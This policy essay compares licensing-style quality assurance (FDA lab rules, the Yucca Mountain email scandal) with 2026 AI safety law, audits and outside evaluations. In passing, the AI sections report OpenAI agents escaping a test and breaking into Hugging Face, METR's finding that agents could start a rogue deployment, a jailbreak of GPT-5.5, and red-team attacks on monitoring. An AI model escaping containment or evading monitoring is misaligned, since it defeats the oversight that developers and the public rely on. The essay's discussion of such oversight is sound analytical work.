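When its inspectors did examine them, they found serious problems at several laboratories. The most notorious was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that carried out a large share of the country's toxicity testing. Its staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording the change. Their notes used "TBD" for animals "too badly decomposed" to examine. In 1983, a federal jury convicted three former managers of fraud. Someone who read only the finished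 reports would have had little chance of noticing the fraud.

The FDA responded with the Good Laboratory Practice regulations (21 CFR Part 58), which took effect in 1979. Each study must have a written plan and a study director, the scientist responsible for the study as a whole. Staff have to record data promptly, with a date and their initials. Anyone who changes an entry must leave the original legible and give the reason.

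Each laboratory must also have a *quality assurance unit*. For any given study, the unit's staff must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct it. They inspect the study while it is under way and report problems to the study director and to management. They then compare the final report with the raw data and sign a statement that gives the dates of their inspections. They also keep a list of all the laboratory's studies, which makes it harder for the laboratory to hide a study whose result it dislikes.

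The FDA does not accept studies from a laboratory that refuses an inspection. It can also disqualify a laboratory whose violations have undermined its results, if milder penalties would not suffice. Its inspectors can confirm that the quality assurance unit did its work, but the regulations exempt the unit's findings from routine inspection. This lets the unit's staff write frankly about problems, although outsiders learn less about what the staff found.

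The separation is limited because the unit's staff work for the laboratory, and someone who inspects one study may direct another. Their job is mainly to check whether the scientists followed the plan and reported the data correctly, not whether the plan was good. A laboratory can therefore comply fully and still run an experiment that is unlikely to detect the harm in question.

### The models behind the Yucca Mountain safety case

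Nuclear waste can remain highly radioactive for hundreds of thousands of years, so nobody can test a repository for as long as it has to work. The government's safety standard originally covered 10,000 years, and after a court ruling in 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed extending it to a million. The Department of Energy therefore had to rely on computer models of events such as earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and the movement of water.

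One of the models estimated *infiltration*, the amount of rain that sinks too deep into the ground to evaporate or be taken up by plants. This water could damage the waste containers and carry radioactive material out of the mountain. DOE fed the infiltration estimates into models of the rock below, then fed those models' results into a model of the whole repository, so an error in the infiltration model could affect all the later ones.

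Scientists at the US Geological Survey (USGS) had studied infiltration at the site since the early 1980s. Their program divided the land into 30-metre squares. For each square, it started with the rainfall and subtracted the water that evaporated, entered plants or ran off. The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board's *Technical Evaluation of U.S. Department of Energy Yucca Mountain Infiltration Estimates* (2007) gives their result for the present climate as 3.6 mm a year, out of 189 mm of rain and snow. Because only about 2% of the water was left, an error in the subtracted amounts equal to 2% of the rainfall would double the estimate or reduce it to almost nothing.

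### What the emails suggested

In November 2004, contractors deciding which old emails belonged in the licensing database found messages in which USGS employees seemed to describe faking quality assurance records. In one message, which a congressional committee published and the Associated Press (2005) quoted, an employee who had no idea when certain programs had been installed wrote, "So I've made up the dates and names." The same employee offered to "make up more stuff" if anyone needed more proof, and told a colleague about keeping two sets of files, one of them to "keep QA happy".

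The employees had written most of the messages between 1998 and 2000. DOE disclosed them in March 2005. It called the behaviour "completely unacceptable" and referred the matter to its inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the department (Department of Energy, 2005).

A false installation date makes it impossible to confirm which program produced a result, but does not change the result. According to ENN's *No Criminal Charges in Yucca E-Mail Controversy*, some of the messages also suggested deleting inconvenient data, which could have changed the estimates. The Los Angeles Times (2006) reported that Nevada politicians accused the scientists of altering data to reach a conclusion they had chosen in advance.

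The inspectors general of DOE and the Department of the Interior, which oversees the USGS, investigated together, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. DOE's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, told Congress that prosecutors had said they "could not show intent" and that the actions were not serious enough to be criminal.

DOE's own review was more favourable. Dalton (2007), in *Investigation Finds 'No Evidence' Of Yucca Document Falsification*, reported that the department examined emails, employee records and reports of defects and found no evidence of falsified documents. That finding is hard to reconcile with an employee's message about making up dates. The employee may have been joking or exaggerating, but DOE needed the licence, so a hostile reader would have little reason to accept its interpretation.

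### Whether the science was wrong

The Department of Energy's *Evaluation of Technical Impact on the Yucca Mountain Project Technical Basis* (2006) compared the infiltration estimates with independent estimates from Nevada and other dry parts of the western United States, and found them consistent. This was fairly weak evidence, because an estimate can be plausible for a dry region and still be wrong for Yucca Mountain. Scientists at Idaho National Laboratory then reviewed the USGS work directly and found that it had a sound technical basis and that its faults were mainly failures to follow quality assurance procedures.

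The most informative check came from the replacement infiltration model, which DOE asked Sandia, another of its laboratories, to develop. Sandia's estimate for the present climate was 14.3 mm a year, about four times the old figure. Either estimate could have been badly wrong, and comparing the totals would not have shown which one or why.

Sandia therefore ran both programs on a single valley with the same inputs. It also ran the USGS program with and without the loss of water from shallow bedrock through evaporation and plant roots, a process that Sandia's program left out.

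| Soil and rock properties used | Sandia program | USGS program, bedrock loss off | USGS program, bedrock loss on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia's | 37 mm | 42 mm | 23 mm |
| USGS's | 14 mm | 12 mm | 8 mm |

When both programs used the same properties and left out loss from bedrock, they nearly agreed, giving 37 and 42 mm with one set of properties and 14 and 12 mm with the other. Changing the properties changed the answer by a factor of about three. A serious coding mistake was therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the two estimates. Most of the gap came from the inputs, and some came from whether loss from bedrock was included.

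The USGS had better inputs in several respects. It had measured soil and rock at Yucca Mountain for years and adjusted its model to match changes in moisture there. Sandia estimated some soil properties from similar soils in Washington state and did not adjust its model to infiltration data from the mountain. The rock's temperature and salt content also best fitted the lower part of Sandia's range. The low value Sandia tested was 4.0 mm, close to the USGS figure of 3.6 mm.

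The U.S. Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board, an independent panel of experts that advises Congress and DOE, found no significant errors in the USGS estimates. It considered Sandia's estimates less consistent with the evidence, although Sandia had represented uncertainty more fully. DOE gave more weight to the lower of the new estimates to make them fit other data. The Board refused to endorse this adjustment because it lacked a strong technical basis.

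The replacement was therefore probably less accurate than the work it replaced. But at least it probably erred on the side of caution, since more water would normally make a repository look less safe.

### Whether it could be defended

DOE officials recognised early on that the science could be right but unusable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Yucca Mountain E-Mails May Jeopardize Project, Officials Fear*, internal memos described the likely technical impact as low but "the credibility and defensibility of the technical work" as in question.

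A lawyer for Nevada could have asked at a hearing which version of a program had produced an infiltration map, and when that version was installed. DOE might have had a record with a date and a name, but after the emails nobody could rely on it. DOE could not have answered the question by showing that the map agreed with measurements elsewhere. The lawyer could then have asked which other records the same people had made up.

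DOE had an alternative to starting again. GAO reports that the NRC allowed applicants to use data collected outside a quality assurance programme if they put the data through prescribed tests. The Board recommended this for relevant USGS measurements with poor records. Some soil-depth measurements were older than the project's quality assurance rules and had never entered its approved database, so later work that had to comply with the rules left them out. Retesting these data would have let DOE keep useful evidence without relying on the old records.

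### What the rework cost

GAO's *Yucca Mountain Project* (2007) gives the estimated costs of DOE's response in the 2005 and 2006 financial years.

| Response to the emails | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Replacing the infiltration model | $10.7 million |
| Reviewing emails, investigating and answering questions | $4.2 million |
| Assessing and revising models that used its results | $2.5 million |
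| Independent review and oversight of the scientific work | $2.5 million |
| Early work on the original model | $0.4 million |
| Training | $0.3 million |

The total was about $20.5 million, and DOE planned to spend at least $5.1 million more on scientific rework in 2007. GAO did not verify the agencies' estimates, which may include work they would have done anyway. Idaho's review of the old software cost about $2.2 million and found the old model sound. The new model cost nearly six times as much, about $12.9 million including the planned spending.

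Searching for similar problems among the project's roughly 14 million emails was also laborious. Reviewers read more than 50,000 and ran keyword searches on samples containing nearly a million others. GAO reports that they identified seven new issues.

These sums were tiny compared with the $12.1 billion that the project had already cost, but delay could cost much more. The government had promised to start taking waste from power companies in 1998 and owed them damages because it had not. GAO reported that each year of delay beyond 2017 could increase the government's liability by up to $500 million. At that rate, if the emails caused even one month of this delay, it could cost about $42 million, twice as much as the direct response. Nobody can say exactly how much delay the emails caused, because DOE had other reasons for deciding not to file a draft application in September 2005. It also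 wanted to simplify the repository's design and allow for a possible change in the radiation standard.

### What GAO found before the application

GAO's 2006 report traces the project's quality assurance problems back to the 1980s, long before the emails. In 1989, the NRC concluded that DOE and its main contractors still had no acceptable programme. The NRC saw significant progress by 1992 but found new problems in 1994.

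By the late 1990s, DOE had written most of the procedures the NRC wanted, and its own auditors began to find defects in the work itself. In 1998, a team found that 87% of the project's models did not meet the requirements for showing that they could predict geological events accurately, though this did not mean the models were wrong. Staff also could not trace some important data to their sources. DOE made corrections and declared the matter closed, but similar faults in models and software reappeared in 2001 and 2003. DOE attributed the recurrence in 2001 partly to ineffective procedures and partly to employees' fear of reprisals for raising concerns.

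In 2004, before the emails came to light, DOE assigned about 150 people to repair the scientific reports behind its application. They judged that 89 of roughly 110 reports needed more work. Over eight months, they dealt with more than 3,700 problems, which cost about $20 million, or about $5,400 per problem. They assumed that some other reports, which contained work by the USGS employees, already met the standards. DOE checked these reports after discovering the emails and found that they did not.

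GAO blamed DOE for trying to repair quality at the end instead of producing sound work from the start. It also criticised the one-page chart of coloured blocks managers used to monitor the project. In August 2005, the block for the working environment showed good performance, although four staff survey results that made up a quarter of its score indicated a need for more attention. DOE changed the indicators' definitions so often that managers could not tell whether a new colour reflected better work or a new definition.

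A separate trend report had a similar weakness. DOE wanted the teams doing the work to find at least 80% of significant problems themselves. In one quarter they found about 35%, but the report did not mention the target and repeated a conclusion that this did not need management's attention.

By August 2007, DOE had replaced about 250 indicators with four and begun monthly reviews led by the programme's head. One official told GAO that the old system had tracked what people could measure rather than what they should measure. GAO credited DOE with real progress but was not sure it would last. In 2006, outside experts had examined ten parts of the quality assurance programme and found that eight were not working effectively.

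DOE filed its application in June 2008, but the government abandoned the project in 2010. The NRC's staff later concluded that the repository would meet the requirements for long-term safety, but the commissioners never decided whether to grant the licence.

### Why the required programmes did not prevent it

The legal duty helped expose the problem. DOE's contractors were reading old emails only because the licensing rules required them to assemble documents for the database. The duty also forced DOE to act on what they found. If DOE hadn't needed a licence, it could have cited the favourable scientific reviews and kept the old model.

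But the USGS employees had been working under a quality assurance programme all along. In 1986, 12 years before the first of the emails, DOE had even stopped some USGS work because staff there did not appreciate the importance of quality assurance. ENN reports that at least one supervisor knew about the emails around the time they were written. Senior DOE managers learned of them about six years later, four months after the contractors had found them. Friedman's office also found that the team sorting emails for the database had entered no problems into the project's system for correcting defects, although its rules required this.

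One reason is that the NRC had little formal power over the project before DOE applied for a license. Its staff could observe audits, comment and warn, but they couldn't reject the work until DOE submitted it in an application. The threat of refusal therefore influenced DOE most as the filing date approached, when much of the science was many years old. A regulator that had to approve the data and models in stages might have found the problem sooner.

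The case doesn't show that the programme failed overall, because nobody knows how many defects it prevented and there was no similar project without legal requirements for comparison. The list of faults is also long partly because the rules required DOE to look for faults and record them, so an organisation that kept no such records would have appeared to have fewer problems.

### The criticism that regulation rewards paperwork

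Critics of regulated quality assurance argue that it teaches people to produce the right records instead of doing the work properly. The emails partly support this criticism. An employee who had forgotten an installation date could admit to a violation or invent a date, and inventing one was easier. As early as 1984, people on the project had told the NRC that quality assurance was "unnecessary, burdensome, and an imposition". DOE later acknowledged that its procedures were typically too burdensome and impeded work.

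Some of DOE's response to the emails also suggests more concern with appearances than with quality. DOE and the USGS spent roughly $340,000 on training and related activities. About $286,000 of that went on how employees should handle emails, including a template and lessons in using it, and about $54,000 went on a one-day seminar on quality assurance. In December 2006, outside reviewers found that staff were trying to have reports of defects classed as less serious, to deflect responsibility, instead of dealing with the causes. Haddon-Cave made much the same complaint about the Nimrod's "tick-box" safety case.

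Good Laboratory Practice has attracted similar criticism. In 2009, the biologist John Peterson Myers and colleagues objected to how regulators had assessed bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. The regulators had relied on a few industry studies that followed Good Laboratory Practice and given little weight to a much larger number of university studies that did not. A study can have excellent records even if its methods are too insensitive to detect harm.

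For both regulators, good records are only one requirement. The NRC wanted an application to be technically adequate as well as complete, clearly explained and traceable, and it planned to spend up to two years on the technical review. The FDA's regulations are meant to protect the quality and integrity of safety data, but its scientists still have to judge what the data mean, which they can't do without knowing whether the test animals existed.

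Errors in records can also be dangerous. DOE's engineers removed a water-based fire-suppression system from the plans for a building that would handle spent nuclear fuel, because water could help start a nuclear reaction if fuel escaped inside. GAO found that some design documents did not reflect the change. A builder who followed one of those documents could have installed the system.

In another case, NRC staff watching an audit in 2005 became concerned that scientists had not properly calibrated the humidity gauges for some experiments. DOE later ruled that it could not use the work in its application. An uncalibrated gauge can give wrong readings, and nobody could go back and check what the humidity had been.

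The reply is convincing about why records are necessary, but less convincing about how the Yucca Mountain project used them. The Board accepted that research could be valuable even if scientists had not strictly followed quality assurance procedures. It also warned that following them strictly "is not by itself sufficient to guarantee sound technical and scientific analyses". DOE's replacement model was better documented than the original, but its estimates were probably worse.

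An organisation can reduce the temptation to invent records by making it acceptable to say that a record is missing. If the employee who did not know the installation date had been able to write "unknown", a colleague could have reinstalled the program, rerun the calculation and recorded whether the result matched.

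## What the law requires of AI developers and what they do by choice

As of December 2026, a company can release an AI model in the United States or the European Union without first convincing a regulator that it is safe. The law does require the developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of a catastrophe, disclose some of the results and avoid false statements about them. But developers choose most of their own tests and outside reviewers.

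### The EU AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Their providers must evaluate the models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and document their attempts to make the models misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the systemic risks.

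These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Amendments have delayed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or later, but they have not delayed Article 55.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail how to comply. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter asks for three qualities in an evaluation:

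- *internal validity*, meaning that the result is true of the test itself and does not come from a faulty method
- *external validity*, meaning that the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test
- *reproducibility*, meaning that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions

A misconfigured task undermines internal validity, a simulated network without defenders can undermine external validity, and a report that omits the inference engine undermines reproducibility. The Code leaves evaluators to work out which checks would establish each quality. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it also calls for outside reviewers to have "appropriate" access without specifying what that means.

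Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that have not signed must still comply with Article 55, but have to demonstrate compliance another way.

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

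The AI Office first used these powers in late August, when it sent formal questions to providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the questions to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Some of the questions concerned independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission can fine a provider for incorrect or misleading answers.

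Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects few large fines in the first year. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), he says that an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt companies more than a fine. Such an order would resemble a licensing regulator's refusal, except that the model stays on sale until the regulator learns of a problem and acts. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

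### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

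No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not make such statements about how they follow their frameworks. Only large developers face a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it.

California's rule exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that miscounted its survey answers could argue that the mistake was honest and its procedures were reasonable. Good records of who checked the numbers would support that defence, so the exemption gives developers some reason to practise quality assurance. The nuclear accuracy rule, by contrast, covers honest mistakes if they are material.

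Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, would have required annual independent audits from 2030. A California State Assembly analysis lists late changes that added the good-faith exception, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result "foundational but limited". One limit is that each developer writes the framework it has to follow, so a developer that writes a vague one can hardly violate it.

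New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final amended version in March 2026, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The act uses the same thresholds as California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first false statement or missing report and up to $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

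Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and added a requirement for annual independent audits starting in 2028. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The state will receive the full audit reports, and the public will see redacted summaries.

### Licensing proposals

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. China's rules come closer, because since 2023 many companies there have had to complete a security assessment and register a generative AI service with the government before offering it to the public. The assessment deals largely with prohibited content and doesn't cover models that companies use internally.

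American proposals for licensing also date from 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that year that a new agency should license the most capable models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a licensing body. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is narrower. It would forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, though they would not have to pass the tests. The department, which had difficulties with its own evidence at Yucca Mountain, would examine the developers' evidence.

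In September 2026, Senator Mark Warner asked Congress for mandatory testing, evaluation and incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία στον Λευκό Οίκο για τέσσερα επίπεδα ελέγχου της AI* (2026). Federal incident reporting would mainly extend requirements that three states have already passed. Mandatory testing would change more, because the states let each developer choose its own tests. Soares reports that other lawmakers want developers to have a "kill switch" for suspending dangerous models, which would limit the damage from a bad decision but not improve the evidence behind it.

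### Voluntary commitments

Much of what developers do goes beyond these laws. SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments, so Anthropic's detailed risk reports are largely voluntary. NIST's guidance on evaluations is voluntary too.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. The internal team resembles the quality assurance unit in a drug-testing laboratory, but no regulator inspects its work. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord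 "morally binding".

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Missing these dates would not break any law, but a large developer that falsely claimed to have met them might violate California's rule on false statements.

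### The terms of outside access

METR worked with developers under at least three arrangements in 2026. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve METR's post.

METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust.

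The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any company could leave silently before approving the release of its private information. Such departures could bias the results of this kind of exercise. Suppose ten companies join, three of them have serious problems, and two of those three leave. Readers would see serious problems at one of eight companies, when three of the original ten had them.

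Companies could also redact their information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions, including which redactions it resisted. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out indefensible claims is good practice, as long as favourable claims have to meet the same standard.

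Anthropic offered much closer access in October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

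Other evaluators have less freedom to publish their findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

A security consultant quoted by Global Security Mag objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." The volume of records supports this. Anthropic's August search for security incidents left 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need almost 3,200 working days to finish. A team that size has to rely on samples and automated scanners, so its access needs to include the means to test those scanners.

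METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. An evaluator in this position still risks losing access if it upsets a developer.

Government institutes also depend on developers' cooperation. AISI took six hours to find one method that bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every kind of request it tested. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. A licensing regulator could have delayed the release until the test was complete.

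### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside reviewers also need staff who can talk to them freely. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was conducting an outside investigation of the break-in.

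Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing OpenAI's intellectual property.

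In their open letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers wrote that they had coordinated outside communication with board members and senior executives. They also denied leaking information for a news article, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said that Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and reported this to an executive.

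OpenAI said the three researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no further detail about what the researchers had done.

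Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation. The dismissals could discourage openness even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because an employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may tell METR as little as possible.

OpenAI has not stopped working with outside evaluators. METR's *Updates* includes a 22 October report on a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found new vulnerabilities. They may have done the work before the dismissals, though.

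Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act has protected American nuclear workers for decades. It forbids employers to punish workers who report safety violations to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or to the employer itself. Workers can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay. If a company retaliates, the NRC can also fine it or suspend its licence under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.7. Both rules cover contractors' staff.

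SB 53 gives similar rights to employees at AI companies who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or people with the right authority inside the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

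SB 53 does not list METR as a recipient, so it does not specifically protect what an employee tells METR. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify, depending on what he reported and to whom. The nuclear rules do not list private evaluators either, but the outside inspector in that industry is the NRC, and workers have a legal right to talk to it. Even with legal protection, some employees at Yucca Mountain were afraid to raise concerns.

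### Licensing, AI law and voluntary practice compared

The licensing column describes the American nuclear and drug rules.

| | Licensing | AI law in December 2026 | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The regulator | The EU sets broad duties; in the US states, developers write their own frameworks | The developer, sometimes following NIST or the EU Code |
| Who checks | Separate staff at the applicant or laboratory, then the regulator | Mainly the developer; the AI Office can investigate; Illinois requires auditors from 2028 | Evaluators the developer invites |
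| When | Before the activity starts | Developers report by the time of release; regulators mostly act afterwards | Whenever the two sides agree |
| Access to raw data | The regulator can inspect records | The AI Office can demand documents and access to models; California mostly receives summaries | By negotiation, with redactions |
| Penalty for false statements | Fines, loss of the licence, or prosecution if deliberate | California: up to $1 million; EU: up to 3% of turnover for misleading the regulator | Loss of reputation, unless a law also applies |
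| Power to refuse | Yes | No prior approval; the EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal | None |
| Protection of staff | Nuclear: federal law forbids retaliation, and the NRC can punish it | California protects certain reports; the EU has an anonymous reporting tool | Company policy |

### The case for licensing-grade duties

Supporters of stricter rules want independent checks, compulsory records and a regulator that can refuse approval. Each could be adopted separately, and the case for some is stronger than for others.

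The clearest advantage of legally required review over voluntary review is independence. AI developers choose their reviewers and negotiate what the reviewers can see. A drug-testing laboratory can turn away an FDA inspector, but the FDA will then reject its studies. The law does not guarantee independence in practice, since a laboratory's quality assurance staff work for the laboratory, and the NRC had little power over Yucca Mountain before the licence application. These are weaknesses in how governments have designed licensing, but AI developers have even more control over the reviewers they invite.

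Qin and Tong found that 110 of 124 published evaluation claims lacked the evidence needed to reconstruct them, a problem that compulsory records would address. Storing logs costs little compared with running a large evaluation. The usual objection is that people who must produce records may invent them, as the emails from Yucca Mountain suggest. This is less of a risk for AI evaluators, because their software can save most records automatically.

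Larger consequences would give careful checkers more influence inside a company. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million, the smallest that California counts as large. The EU's maximum fine for a company with €500 million in turnover is €15 million, or 3%. A refusal to let the developer sell its model could cost it much more than either fine.

Heavier penalties could also make developers disclose less, because a report full of specific claims gives a prosecutor more to examine than a page of generalities does. Setting minimum contents for reports would weaken this incentive, as would leniency for errors that developers report themselves. California sets minimum contents, though the summaries it requires can be brief, and it has no such leniency.

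### The case against

Licensing works best when a regulator knows what to measure and how well the applicant must score. AI evaluators often know neither. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. A large share of safety test items may also be faulty. A pass mark based on such scores would be arbitrary. One reply is that regulators can start with requirements that need no pass mark, such as keeping logs, reporting error bars and disclosing every run. Another is that poor measurement is a reason to withhold approval, because the applicant bears the burden of proof.

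The second reply reveals the main disagreement. If nobody can yet produce good evidence that a powerful model is safe, strict licensing amounts to a ban until somebody can. People who think the danger is grave may accept that, but others will object to giving up large benefits because of an unproven risk. Better quality assurance can show how weak the evidence is, but people will still have to decide who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty.

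The cost of the checks themselves is a weaker objection, at least for large developers. Under the earlier assumptions, three experts could review a 500-task test for $75,000. Ten such reviews would cost $750,000, or 0.15% of $500 million in revenue. Paperwork and delay would add to the cost, as they did at Yucca Mountain. A revenue threshold protects small companies from these costs, but it also exempts those with dangerous models.

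Delay is a more serious problem. The NRC's planned review of the Yucca Mountain application would have taken about two years. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so a regulator that slow would often approve a model after its developer had replaced it. A regulator could instead approve a developer's procedures and inspect them regularly. METR designed its pilot this way, assessing companies periodically rather than each model before release. This approach also covers models that companies use only internally, which a licence for public release would miss.

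Few people can do this work, and AI companies compete for them. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI suggested to Soares that regulators focus on the few providers with the most capable models. That would mean fewer reviews, but each would still need specialists in several fields. Regulators can charge fees, as the NRC does, but funding alone will not quickly increase the number of experienced examiners.

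Critics also worry that regulation would keep developers using methods that researchers still need to change. If a regulator had made SWE-bench Verified compulsory in 2024, developers might still have to report it, although OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. The EU's Code avoids this by naming qualities, such as reproducibility, instead of particular tests, but this leaves some requirements vague, such as the one for "appropriate" access. A regulator could update a list of acceptable methods each year and let applicants use others if they justify them.

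### Accredited auditors

Governments could adopt some features of licensing without requiring approval for every model. Illinois, for example, has chosen mandatory audits. During debate on the Illinois bill, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits.

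Both can be right, because capable auditors may exist without anyone knowing who they are. *Accreditation* means that a recognised body tests auditors before they may work. The body could plant 20 defects in an evaluation and require candidates to find at least 16. If the defects were equally hard to find, an auditor who typically finds 90% of defects would pass about 96% of the time, and one who typically finds 60% would pass about 5% of the time. The body would need new defects for each round, or candidates would learn the answers.

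Illinois requires auditors to have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). But the developer hires the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The state could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors and collecting the fee from the developer. The audits also check compliance with the developer's own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass.

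### Graded assurance levels

Regulators could also require more checking as a model becomes more dangerous, perhaps in levels like Anthropic's three tiers of access. Anthropic adopted those tiers voluntarily and decides who gets which one.

| Level | What reviewers receive | What they can check | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The full report and answers to questions | Wording, arithmetic and inferences | The model is far below every danger threshold |
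| 2 | Logs, settings, code and a complete list of runs | Whether the results are correct and complete | The model is near a threshold |
| 3 | Access to internal systems, private interviews and the right to run new tests | Whether the company's account matches its practice | The model is above a threshold, or its safety depends on the company's monitoring |

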